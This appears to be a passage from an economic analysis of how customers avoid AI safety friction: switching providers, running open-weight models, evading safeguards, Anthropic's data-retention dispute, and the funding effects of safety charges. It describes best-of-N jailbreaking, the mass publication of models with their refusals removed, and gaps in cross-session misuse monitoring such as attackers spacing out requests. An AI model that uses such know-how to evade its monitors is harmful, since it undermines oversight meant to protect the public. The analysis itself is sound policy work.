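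Tunguz (2026), an investor, reported that open-weight models had reached 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens he could assign to named models, but warned that the platform "is not the whole AI economy". OpenRouter attracts people who want to compare models and switch between them. Spending records from Ramp's business customers show a much smaller shift. Among those that spent money on AI, 6.1% paid for platforms that offer open-weight and Chinese models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January (Fortune, 2026). Some of these firms probably still pay Anthropic or OpenAI.

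How much revenue a refusal costs depends on whether the customer moves one task or everything. If a firm sends only the refused 5% of its work elsewhere, the provider loses about 5% of the margin it earns from that firm, but it loses all of it if the firm decides that maintaining two systems is too much trouble and leaves. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, find that an OpenRouter account's most-used model typically takes about 79% of its tokens. So even where changing models is easy, most customers don't send each request to the model they expect to cause the least friction. Having one main model makes small losses less likely but makes a complete departure, like Lindy's, more costly.

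Customers can also stop using a model without leaving its provider. Aubakirova and colleagues found that even among the groups of new users that stayed longest with one model, only about 40% were still using it five months later. Some of the rest may have moved to a newer model from the same company, and some users who left DeepSeek's models came back after a few months.

Users who switch to another closed model pay that model's developer, who may spend part of the money on safety. If they switch to an open-weight model instead, they pay whichever company runs it. Many licenses don't require that company to pay the developer anything, so the users' money may then no longer fund safety research anywhere.

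### Reactions to safety routing in ChatGPT

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a safeguard that ChatGPT users could not turn off. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT could pass a message to a different model that OpenAI had designed to handle such topics with extra care. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the change of model was temporary and applied to single messages (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). ChatGPT would name the model in use if asked. OpenAI had first described the routing as a measure for moments of "acute distress", but The Decoder pointed out that Turley's statement covered a much wider range of conversations.

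Many users were angry, especially those who paid. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who objected to "silent overrides" and argued that adults should choose a model that suits their own tolerance for risk. The Decoder reports that users told OpenAI the triggers were often trivial, such as venting about work or fictional violence in a Dungeons & Dragons game.

The subscriber who started the forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* said his conversations stayed on the restricted model whatever he wrote, which contradicts Turley's description. He suspected a bug. In the thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), one participant defended the change, arguing that people had been using the older model's storytelling to encourage dangerous, delusional acts.

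In these complaints, subscribers objected both to the more cautious answers and to paying for one model and getting another. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how furious users were a month earlier, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and took away the choice of older models. That change was not a safeguard, so some of the anger at safety routing would probably have followed any forced change of model.

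None of these accounts includes the number of cancellations, so the reaction can't be used to estimate lost revenue. The most worrying departures for user safety are the few users in real distress who move to a service without any such safeguard, because they are the people OpenAI built the safeguard for.

### Running an open-weight model

Users can run a small open-weight model on a suitable computer or pay a company to host a large one. Developers often train these models to refuse dangerous requests before releasing them, and unaltered copies keep those refusals. But the copies lack the safeguards that developers run separately on their own services, such as classifiers, monitoring and identity checks, unless the new host adds its own.

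Some people also remove a model's trained refusals and publish the modified model. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original models of this kind on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, from January 2024 to early March 2026. Others had repackaged them into 8,164 compressed copies that run more easily on ordinary computers. Publishers released about 89 originals a month until a tool automated the work in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards.

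This form of avoidance is hard to reverse because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people may already have saved. By contrast, a provider can withdraw an exemption or change a default setting. One account had published 936 of the compressed versions. After the researchers collected their data, its profile and models were no longer on Hugging Face, but copies derived from them remained elsewhere.

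10a Labs counted publications, not downloads or users, so in these figures a model that nobody uses counts as much as a popular one. It also relied on a single AI model to classify the entries, without checking its accuracy against human judgments.

The researchers found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that use or recommend an altered model. They classified 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning built for purposes such as fraud or hacking. The other 75% could serve honest or harmful purposes. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before the supply of altered models jumped, while they were becoming easier to install, so convenience may matter more than the number of models available.

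People who run a model on their own machines pay for hardware and electricity, and the developer whose service they left receives nothing. OpenRouter does not record this use, so its figures understate how much people use open-weight models, particularly the small ones.

Companies also sell access to altered models. Venice.ai offers them alongside ordinary ones, including Claude and GPT models. It charges $0.20 per million input tokens for a model it markets as uncensored, according to 10a Labs, while OpenAI charges $5.00 for GPT-5.5, according to another August article in Fortune (2026). Switching from GPT-5.5 to Venice's model to avoid refusals also cuts the price of input tokens by 96%, so sales figures can't show whether customers care more about avoiding refusals or about saving money.

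Businesses also say they choose open-weight models because they can adapt them to their own work and worry less that a provider will train a competing product on their data, according to the August Fortune article reporting Ramp's figures. The worry about data is close to a complaint about safety friction. A firm is avoiding a safeguard if it leaves because a safety rule requires the provider to store its prompts, but not if it leaves to protect trade secrets from a competitor. Spending records show the same purchase in both cases.

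### How the open-weight lag limits friction

Users will accept more friction from a model that is much better than the alternatives. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. For each day from January 1 to May 28, its researchers used Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, to find the most recent date on which no closed model was clearly better than that day's best open-weight model.

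The estimate depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch recalculated both models' scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open-weight model's best estimate must instead be higher than the closed model's, the lag rises to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

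Epoch says the true lag may be longer, for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Closed laboratories also keep some of their strongest models unreleased, so those models don't enter the comparison.

Other estimates fall in a similar range. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Interconnects estimates that the gap has been roughly three to seven months since early 2025, but cautions that benchmarks test models in simpler setups than the coding tools people use.

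The lag also varies by subject, and in October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Such leads can shrink quickly. Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivaled Anthropic's and OpenAI's best on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Those benchmarks may not measure the capabilities he meant.

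The limit on friction can be written as an inequality. Let v be what a customer gains from the closed model's answer and p its price. Let v′ and p′ be the same amounts for the best open-weight alternative, k the cost of switching, and x the friction that the customer would escape by switching, all in dollars. The customer stays as long as

x < (v − v′) − (p − p′) + k

Suppose a job is worth $100 to a firm when done with a closed model and $70 with an open-weight one. Using the closed model costs $20, using the open-weight one costs $2, and switching would cost $5. The firm will tolerate up to $17 of friction, which is the $30 difference in value minus the $18 difference in price plus the $5 switching cost. If a new open-weight model at the same price makes the job worth $85 instead of $70, the limit falls to $2. If it makes the job worth $90, the firm will leave even without any friction.

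The closed developer will probably have released a better model by then too, but this helps it keep a customer only if the customer's task benefits from the improvement. An office that summarizes invoices may have had all the capability it needs for a year. For that office v − v′ is close to zero, and only the trouble of switching keeps it with the provider. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can already do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth. The provider has more room before it loses customers with very difficult work, where a few months of progress can decide whether the model succeeds at all.

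Higher prices and added friction both give customers less reason to stay, but only higher prices bring in money that could fund safety research. In the example, adding $10 to the price reduces the firm's reason to stay by $10, and so does adding $10 worth of paperwork. A provider that charges a high margin can therefore add less friction before it loses customers, unless its model is far ahead of its competitors' models.

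The lag limits protection as well as revenue. If a provider restricts a dangerous new ability, a determined user may find it some months later in an open-weight model, where the provider's safeguards don't apply. The delay still gives software companies and governments time to prepare. According to Epoch's figures, the lag is somewhat longer in cybersecurity, where delay is especially useful.

### Evading safeguards while remaining a customer

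Some customers get around a safeguard without permission and keep using the same service. Anyone with access can try. Google offers a filter category for jailbreaks and returns a specific error when it blocks one, but it gives no figure for how common jailbreaks are.

Even the provider can't accurately measure how often users avoid safeguards. It can count the attempts it blocks, but a successful attempt may look like any other request. A rise in blocked attempts could mean that more people are trying or that the filter has improved.

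Users who evade safeguards keep paying, so evasion weakens protection without reducing funding, and the provider may not notice until an incident reveals it. A provider that catches one of these users can close the account, but it then loses the revenue.

### The five routes compared

| Route | Who can use it | How common it is | What happens to the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings that the provider offers | Developers on the Gemini API; on Azure, only approved customers can turn filters off | Probably very common on Gemini, where adjustable filters are off by default; unknown on Azure | The provider keeps it |
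| Exemptions negotiated by contract | Mostly large firms | Unknown, but five customers bring in about 25% of Anthropic's revenue | The provider keeps it |
| Moving a task to another provider | Anyone | Common on OpenRouter, mainly for price; the share due to refusals is unknown | It goes to the new provider or host |
| Running an open-weight model | Anyone with a suitable computer or a paid host | About a third of OpenRouter tokens in late 2025 and more in 2026; private use and use of altered models are unknown | It goes to a host, or to hardware and electricity; the original provider gets nothing |
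| Evading safeguards while remaining a customer | Anyone with access, against the provider's wishes | Unknown, and successful attempts are hard to count | The provider keeps it unless it closes the account |

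## The dispute over data retention for Claude Fable 5

Large customers usually negotiate exemptions from safeguards in private, but in 2026 many objected openly to one of Anthropic's safeguards. In June the company began storing prompts and outputs for 30 days when businesses used its most capable models, including businesses with zero data retention terms. Within three months it offered eligible customers a temporary exemption, and in November it began rolling out a system in which customers keep the records themselves. Under that system, most of the automated detection remains, but Anthropic no longer reviews suspicious conversations itself. The amount of revenue Anthropic lost because of the original rule is still unknown.

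### The purpose of the rule

The rule took effect on June 9, 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, it covered Fable and Claude Mythos 5 on every platform that offered them. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for approved partners.

Anthropic's reason was that some misuse is invisible in a single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Suppose each variation has a 1% chance. After 300 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is

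1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

If a user sends 300 near-copies of one prompt over a month, a classifier that checks each request separately won't detect the repetition, but a record of that month's requests would show it.

A provider could catch this attack without storing any text, by counting the blocked requests from each account. But a count would not help against an attacker whose requests all pass the filter. Anthropic gives government espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that becomes visible only across many requests. An attacker might ask for help with a login page one day and with compressing a large set of files the next, and both requests would look like ordinary office work. Stolen credentials are also hard to detect because a thief's individual requests can look just like the real customer's, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude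 logs stay in your cloud* points out.

Storing data for longer helps catch slower attackers but exposes more of a customer's data at any moment. Anthropic argued that detection requires records covering a meaningful period, but Help Net Security notes that the company never explained why that period should be 30 days.

### The customers it affected

The rule affected organizations with zero data retention terms, whether they bought Claude directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They had to turn on data storage before they could use Fable. Individual subscribers were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations for safety purposes. Firms with ordinary business contracts were also unaffected.

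A customer that bought directly from Anthropic could accept data storage for only part of its work. A bank, for example, could turn on storage in one workspace to use Fable on public documents, and keep its client files in another workspace with an older model and zero retention. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that Anthropic also did not apply the retention rule to the latest version of Opus, its next most expensive line.

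Such a bank stays with the provider but doesn't buy the product with the friction. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens, and its input and output prices were both twice those of Opus 4.8, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*. Anthropic therefore kept the revenue from work that stayed on Opus, but lost any extra money the bank would have spent on Fable.

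### The objections

Anthropic tried to limit the loss of privacy by letting employees read a conversation only if its systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. The reviewers were a small, approved group who used tools that prevented copying, and a log recorded every access. Anthropic deleted most data after 30 days but could keep flagged content for up to two years, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*.

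These limits didn't solve the problem for many regulated firms. A firm that lets another company hold its clients' data may have to notify those clients, rework contracts and satisfy its own storage rules. Other rules restrict who may read privileged legal papers or drug safety reports, which the firm's own staff are already cleared and trained to handle. Help Net Security concludes that customers objected to who would do the review rather than to review itself.

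A provider may also be unable to delete data as promised. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that a court in The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said customers with zero retention were unaffected because it had never held their data.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, though it gives no count. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks, declined to run its verified tests on the model to avoid exposing its private test questions.

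Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 in June while its legal and compliance teams reviewed the model's data retention rules. It worried that staff would share customer information and other confidential material with the model. Microsoft was also cancelling staff licenses for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and moving its developers to its own product. According to TechRadar, the two decisions are probably unrelated. If Microsoft's spending on Claude fell that summer, the retention rules may explain only part of the drop.

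### Zero data retention as a competitive offer

Anthropic warned in a company report that the data retention rule would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)" (quoted in Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*).

In August, OpenAI instead promised zero retention to approved business customers, even on its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that would look for misuse across many requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The records would stay on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's in encrypted form, and OpenAI would learn only what type of activity the system had found.

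As with open-weight models, even modest friction can drive a customer to a closed rival whose model is about as good and costs about the same. If a firm's contracts forbid outside storage, hardly any lead in quality could make up for the friction.

Willing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic retreated after OpenAI adopted zero retention. The order of the announcements fits, but Anthropic had almost certainly begun work on a replacement earlier. Bloomberg reported on that work only a day after OpenAI's post, and Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic told CNBC it had spent hundreds of hours developing the alternative with customers. OpenAI's offer may have influenced the temporary exemption more than the design of the new system.

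By November OpenAI was testing private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its technology processes them. If customers come to expect this, providers competing on privacy could have even less evidence when something goes wrong.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic announced the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. It had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider systemically important worldwide, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Anthropic began rolling out an early version on November 23.

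Under the new system, prompts and outputs must still be available for 30 days, but the customer can keep them in its own cloud account and hold the encryption keys. The cloud company runs Anthropic's software, which carries out occasional 15-minute scans of these records for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials.

When the software finds a possible problem, the customer receives an alert with details of the conversation and decides how to respond. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the company also receives an alert but can't open the conversation.

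| | 30-day rule, from June | Temporary zero retention, from September | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores prompts and outputs | Anthropic or the cloud platform | Neither | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Automated checks on each request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated searches of stored records across sessions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who reviews a flagged conversation | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Nobody at Anthropic, which has no stored copy | The customer's staff |

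Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, and the price per token stays the same, but the customer pays its cloud company to store and move the data. Turow expects this to be "immaterial" next to the customer's other cloud storage fees, which is plausible because a million tokens of text take up only about four megabytes. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte a month, storing them for a month would cost less than a hundredth of a cent, while Fable 5's price was $10 to read them or $50 to write them.

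Staff time is probably the larger cost. If a firm gets ten alerts a day and each takes half an hour to check, an employee spends five hours a day on them. Anthropic's reviewers no longer have to do this work, so the customer pays part of the cost of the safeguard. If the customer would have accepted the June rule anyway, Anthropic may have slightly more money for research.

### The protection that Anthropic kept and gave up

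The new system keeps the month of records and the automated search across sessions, but Anthropic can no longer read a suspicious conversation and judge it for itself. This matters little when a thief has stolen a customer's credentials, because the customer also wants to catch the thief. It matters more if the person misusing the model works for the customer and controls its alerts. Anthropic would know that its software had flagged something but would have to decide whether to cut off a paying customer without seeing the evidence.

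Anthropic may also find it harder to detect an attack spread across several firms, since each firm's records are kept in a separate account under separate keys. It might notice similar alerts from several customers at once, depending on how much detail the alerts contain. When Anthropic announced the system, it didn't say how long a period of activity the software would analyze together, so outsiders can't judge how easily an attacker could escape detection by spacing out requests.

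Anthropic gave up more under the temporary exemption, because eligible customers could use Fable for the 12 weeks from September 1 to November 23 without leaving any stored records for Anthropic to search. Those still waiting for the new system in late November could do the same with Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Anthropic limited the exemption mainly to firms' internal applications and kept its real-time classifiers running. It also reserved the right to withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse.

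In June, Anthropic said it needed stored records to detect certain attacks. By September, it was apparently willing to accept weaker detection among selected firms for a few months to keep their business.

Pragya notes in *Anthropic data retention policy changed* that the June rule still applies to users without enterprise contracts, and that a business that requests the new system may not get it. Large firms won the change partly because of how much they spend.

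### Whether the rule reduced revenue

Anthropic discusses Fable's data retention issues on page 49 of its prospectus, according to thezvi. The passage is probably in the risk factors section, which begins on page 26, according to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Companies use risk factors to warn investors about what could go wrong, so a warning there that customers might leave would not show that any did. thezvi's account of the passage includes no estimate of lost revenue, and no published figure appears to isolate the retention rule's effect.

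Anthropic's growth slowed after June. Revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, according to figures in The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026), and to $17.0 billion in the third, according to Rijo. Quarterly growth fell from 148% to 47%, and the increase in dollars fell from $6.9 billion to $5.4 billion.

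The size of the shortfall depends on what growth one expected. If revenue had risen by as many dollars as in the previous quarter, it would have been $1.5 billion higher. If it had risen by the same percentage, it would have been $11.7 billion higher, but hardly any company could sustain that rate. Neither number is an estimate of what the retention rule cost, because several other things changed at about the same time:

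- Export restrictions led Anthropic to disable the models in June, which may have delayed adoption. The interruption would also have reduced second-quarter revenue, though, and so made third-quarter growth look better.
- Users disliked several Opus models, which the retention rule did not cover.
- OpenAI's Astra could have taken customers, but only late in the quarter, since OpenAI had not released it by mid-August.
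- Fable was expensive, and after June 22 many subscribers had to buy usage credits for it. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* treats the September launch as a response to concerns about price as well as retention.
- Demand may dip every summer.

The rule also applied without the temporary exemption for only two of the quarter's three months. Anthropic's excess demand probably softened any loss too.

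Anthropic's customer numbers show no sign of a mass departure. About 11,900 customers were spending at least $100,000 a year in September, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to The Indian Express. But this count uses revenue over the previous 12 months, so it could include a large customer that stopped buying in July. It would also include a bank that stayed on Opus because of the retention rule, even though Anthropic would have lost the extra revenue from Fable.

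Anthropic could estimate the effect from its own records. It would compare customers that had zero retention before June with similar customers that never had it:

effect of the rule ≈ spending growth with zero retention terms − spending growth without them

Suppose spending grew by 30% over the summer among customers with zero retention terms and by 50% among the others. The rule would then have reduced growth by about 20 percentage points among the customers it affected. Astra, the export restrictions and any summer dip would have affected both groups, so the comparison removes much of their influence. If the rule caused the gap, it should narrow after September 1, when eligible customers could use Fable without storage. If it didn't narrow, another difference between the groups, such as slower purchasing at banks, would be a likelier explanation.

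A fourth-quarter recovery in total revenue would be much weaker evidence. thezvi expects Claude Opus 5.5 to cause one, but that model is not on Anthropic's list of models subject to the retention rule.

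## When a safety charge brings in new money

A provider can fund safety research with a safety charge, an amount added to the price of use and reserved for safety work. Some customers will then use less or leave, and the provider will lose the profit on that usage. If the provider was already charging its most profitable price, this loss cancels the gain, and the charge only moves existing profit into the safety budget. If every provider adds the same charge, customers can't avoid it by switching providers, so more of the money is new.

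### Leaving and switching off

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A provider sells one unit of use to each of 100 users at $10 a unit. Each unit costs $6 to serve, including the safeguard, so the margin is $4 a unit, or $400 in total. The provider gives 5% of its revenue to safety research.

| | Units sold | Revenue | Margin | Safety research | Margin left for everything else |
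|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone accepts the safeguard | 100 | $1,000 | $400 | $50 | $350 |
| 10 users leave over friction | 90 | $900 | $360 | $45 | $315 |
| 10 users switch the safeguard off and stay | 100 | $1,000 | $400 | $50 | $350 |

If research received 5% of the margin instead, it would get $20, or $18 after the 10 users left. Research loses a tenth of its money either way. The table leaves out the small saving from not running the safeguard for the 10 users who switch it off.

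### A charge at one provider

Price elasticity is the percentage fall in use that follows a 1% rise in price. Assume it is 2.5 for this provider at every price. At a price of P dollars, the provider then sells

Q = 100 × (P / 10)^−2.5

With this elasticity, $10 is the most profitable price. Raising it by 1%, or 10 cents, would bring in about $10 more from 100 units, but it would also lose $10 in profit from 2.5 fewer units sold at $4 profit each. In general, the most profitable price is the serving cost times elasticity ÷ (elasticity − 1), which here is $6 × 2.5 / 1.5 = $10.

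Now the provider adds a safety charge of 50 cents, and the price rises by the full 50 cents. Use falls to 100 × 1.05^−2.5, or about 88.5 units. Each unit earns $4.50, so the total margin is about $398. The charge accounts for $44 of that, which leaves $354 for everything else, $46 less than before. The whole $44 comes out of margin the provider already had, and lost sales reduce the total margin by almost $2.

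The provider would do better to leave the price at $10 and set aside 50 cents from each sale. Research would get $50 instead of $44, and the total margin would stay at $400. A visible charge brings in no new money, but it may still help by committing the provider to spend money on safety.

### The same charge at every provider

If all providers add 50 cents, including the companies that host open-weight models, customers can't avoid the charge by switching, only by using less AI. If elasticity for the whole market is 0.8, all providers start from the same price, and each keeps its market share, this provider's sales fall to 100 × 1.05^−0.8, or about 96.2 units, and its total margin rises to about $433.

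| | No charge | Charge at one provider | Charge at every provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $10.00 | $10.50 | $10.50 |
| Elasticity | – | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Units sold | 100 | 88.5 | 96.2 |
| Total margin | $400 | $398 | $433 |
| Collected by the charge | – | $44 | $48 |
| Left for everything else | $400 | $354 | $385 |

The charge collects $48, of which $33 is new money and $15 comes from existing margin. The providers could have earned that $33 earlier by raising their prices together. They didn't because any provider that raised its prices alone would have lost customers to the others.

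For a small charge, a simple formula gives the result without working through the whole table:

new share of the charge ≈ 1 − elasticity × (margin ÷ price)

The margin here is 40% of the price. At an elasticity of 2.5, the share of the charge's revenue that is new money is 1 − 2.5 × 0.4 = 0. At an elasticity of 0.8, that share is 68%.

Under the formula, a charge brings in less new money when the provider has high margins, because each lost sale loses more profit. Anthropic's margin in the first half of 2026 was about 85% of revenue, before resellers' fees. At that margin, a charge stops bringing in new money once elasticity reaches about 1.2. At an elasticity of 0.8, only 32% of the charge would be new money.

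The margin in the formula should subtract only the costs that the provider saves when it loses a sale. If the provider in the model had idle computers under long contracts and added the charge alone, its revenue would fall by $71 and its costs would stay the same. If it had more demand than capacity, its sales might not fall and the whole charge could be new money, but it could also have raised its price without a safety charge.

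### Prices set low to gain customers

Some providers charge less than the most profitable price to gain market share. Suppose the provider in the model charges $8, still with an elasticity of 2.5. It sells about 175 units and earns a total margin of $349. Adding a 50-cent safety charge cuts sales to 150 units but raises the total margin to $375. The charge collects $75, of which $26 is money the provider would not have earned without it.

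The charge that brings in that $26 also reduces sales by 14%, and the low price was meant to win sales. A provider that expects today's customers to become more profitable later may decide that the extra money isn't worth the lost sales. Safety research could also end up with less funding if its budget is a share of future revenue.

OpenAI's price cuts in July 2026 are a recent case of competition on price. It cut prices by about 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest version of its model, and by 20% for the mid-range Terra, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). The price of Sol, the most powerful version, didn't change. Axios describes a battle with Anthropic and growing pressure from cheap Chinese models. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, OpenAI says efficiency gains made the model cheaper to run and that it was passing them on to customers. Both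 explanations can be true. Because running costs also fell, the cuts alone don't show that OpenAI now charges less than its most profitable price.

Low prices can win customers quickly. OpenAI discounted Luna and Terra from July 27 to August 14. In that time, daily use of Luna on OpenRouter rose to 13.8 times its earlier level and use of Terra to 5.6 times, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. Use of Sol, which had no discount, rose to only 1.1 times its earlier level. Most of the share OpenAI gained came from other laboratories, and nearly a third of the users who tried a discounted model kept using it.

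If only one provider added a safety charge, it would lose some customers. The effect would probably be much smaller than that of a deep discount, since a 5% increase is easier to ignore, but most of the lost use would again move between providers rather than disappear.

### How much of the charge customers pay

The model assumes full pass-through, meaning that a 50-cent charge raises the price by exactly 50 cents. Providers could pass on less or more. If the provider in the model treats the charge as an extra cost and recalculates its most profitable price, it gets $6.50 × 2.5 / 1.5, or about $10.83. Customers would then pay 83 cents more, use would fall to about 82 units, and the charge would collect only $41.

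This result comes from assuming that elasticity is the same at every price. If customers become more price-sensitive as prices rise, which seems likely when cheaper models are available, the provider would pass on less of the charge.

Developers of closed models rarely change a price after launch. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found price changes in 0.9% of weekly observations for closed models and 10.5% for open-weight ones, weighted by use, in OpenRouter data from 2025. New versions often started at about the same price as the ones they replaced. A developer that wants to avoid an unpopular increase could therefore build the charge into the price of its next model. Customers would find it hard to tell how much of that price was for safety, and researchers would find it hard to measure how customers responded to the charge.

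### Safeguards that attract buyers

So far the charge has paid for nothing that customers want. If it funds a safeguard that makes the product more attractive, it may attract some new buyers even as others leave. In the model, demand would have to be about 13% higher at every price to bring use back from 88.5 units to 100. The provider would then keep its original $400 and have $50 in new money for safety work.

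The extra demand must be counted after subtracting the demand lost to friction. If a safeguard attracts a hospital but drives away a security firm that would have spent as much, total demand has not risen.

Aubakirova and colleagues write in their study of OpenRouter traffic that users will pay more for a model that is significantly better or has a "trust advantage". This is weak support for a safety charge, because we can't tell from the popularity of expensive models how much of their appeal comes from trust and how much from quality. Trust could also mean confidence that the service won't break down. A customer who would pay more to protect its own data may not want to pay for research into whether future models deceive their testers.

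### Measured elasticities

The best available estimates of elasticity are close to 1, much lower than the model's 2.5. They come from OpenRouter and measure short-term responses, so they may understate how many customers a lasting charge would drive away.

Several companies often host the same open-weight model at different prices. Demirer and colleagues compared daily token sales and prices across these hosts, because better models tend to both cost more and sell more, which distorts comparisons between models. Without controls for the model, they found an elasticity of 0.55. Comparing hosts of the same model raised it to 1.08. Their preferred estimate, which also accounts for lasting differences between hosts and each model's daily fluctuations, was 1.11, with a margin of error of roughly 0.4.

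The study covers only open-weight models, because a closed model's price hardly varies between hosts. OpenRouter's software chooses hosts partly by price when customers allow it, so some of the measured response to price is automatic.

Demirer and colleagues expect elasticity for the whole market to be much lower than 1.11, because a customer who changes hosts is still using AI. This fits the assumption that a charge loses fewer sales when all sellers add it than when only one does, though the 0.8 in the model is still invented. They add that firms take time to decide whether and how much to use AI, so long-run elasticity could be higher.

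*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, includes closed models. Their prices changed too little to study each model separately, so Lisk grouped each provider's models into flagship, balanced and value products and tracked each group's average price for 27 weeks. The estimated elasticity was 0.78, assuming the total market is twice the use observed on OpenRouter. If the market is instead 1.5 times the observed use, the estimate rises to 1.10. A group's average price can also fall because customers switch to a cheaper model within it. Lisk used statistical methods to correct for this, but they depend on assumptions that can't be fully tested with the data.

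An elasticity below 1 is odd for a single provider. It means the provider could raise its price, serve fewer tokens and still take in more money. A company trying to maximize current profit would already have done so. Either providers were keeping prices low to gain customers, or many customers respond too slowly for weekly data to capture the change. A firm that has built its software around Claude might need months to test another model and move. A new charge could therefore bring in extra money in its first quarter, but much of that gain could disappear over the following year as customers leave.

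The formula gives a wide range of answers when applied to the estimates. If a lone provider faces an elasticity of 1.11 and has a 40% margin, about 56% of a small charge is new money. With Anthropic's 85% margin, only 6% is new money. If the elasticity were 0.78, as Lisk estimates, a provider with that 85% margin would get 34%. A modest error in measuring elasticity can therefore determine whether a high-margin provider gains anything.

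OpenAI's discounts suggest that customers respond more strongly to large price changes. If Luna's discount matched the 80% cut OpenAI announced that week, the jump in Luna's use on OpenRouter implies an elasticity of about 1.6. The same calculation for Terra, with a 20% cut, gives 7.7, which is implausibly high. Terra's temporary discount may have been deeper than the announced cut, and both models were new, so their use might have risen quickly without a discount.

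Lisk's results also suggest that if closed providers adopted a common charge without open-weight hosts, they would lose few customers to open-weight models. When one product's price rose by 1%, use of another product in the same group, open-weight or closed, rose by about 0.13% on average, while use of a product in the other group rose by less than 0.01%. But the data end on February 22, 2026, just as Chinese models were taking a much larger share of OpenRouter's traffic, so customers may now be more willing to switch between closed and open-weight models.

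### Whether the remaining customers pay more

If some customers can decline a safety charge, the others may have to pay more. Raising $50 from 100 units takes 50 cents a unit. If the buyers of 10 units decline, the rate for the rest must rise to about 56 cents, which gives more of them a reason to decline.

Economists have found a less obvious reason by studying advertising, which viewers put up with in return for free programs. *Platform Siphoning* (Anderson and Gans, 2010) models a broadcaster whose viewers differ in how much they dislike advertisements. Viewers first decide whether to buy a device that removes advertisements, and those who dislike them most buy it. The broadcaster then decides how many to show. It no longer has to limit advertisements to keep the viewers who bought the device, so it shows more to everyone else.

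This example applies their formulas. Suppose the keenest viewer values a program at $1, and the viewer most bothered by advertisements would pay $1 to avoid a full load of them. A full load is the amount at which advertisers would pay nothing for another slot. The broadcaster fills 42% of that load without the device and 47% when viewers can buy it for 20 cents. The viewers who still watch the advertisements are worse off, and there are only about half as many of them as before. The broadcaster's profit also falls by about half, because the extra advertisements don't make up for the lost audience.

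The result reverses if viewers can decide whether to avoid advertisements after seeing how many there are, for example by renting the device month by month. The broadcaster then shows so few advertisements that nobody rents the device, and a cheaper device means fewer advertisements for everyone. Whether the remaining viewers see more advertisements therefore depends on how long a decision to avoid them lasts. In AI, a firm that has rebuilt its systems around an open-weight model resembles the buyer of a device, while a developer who can change a filter setting at any time is closer to the renter.

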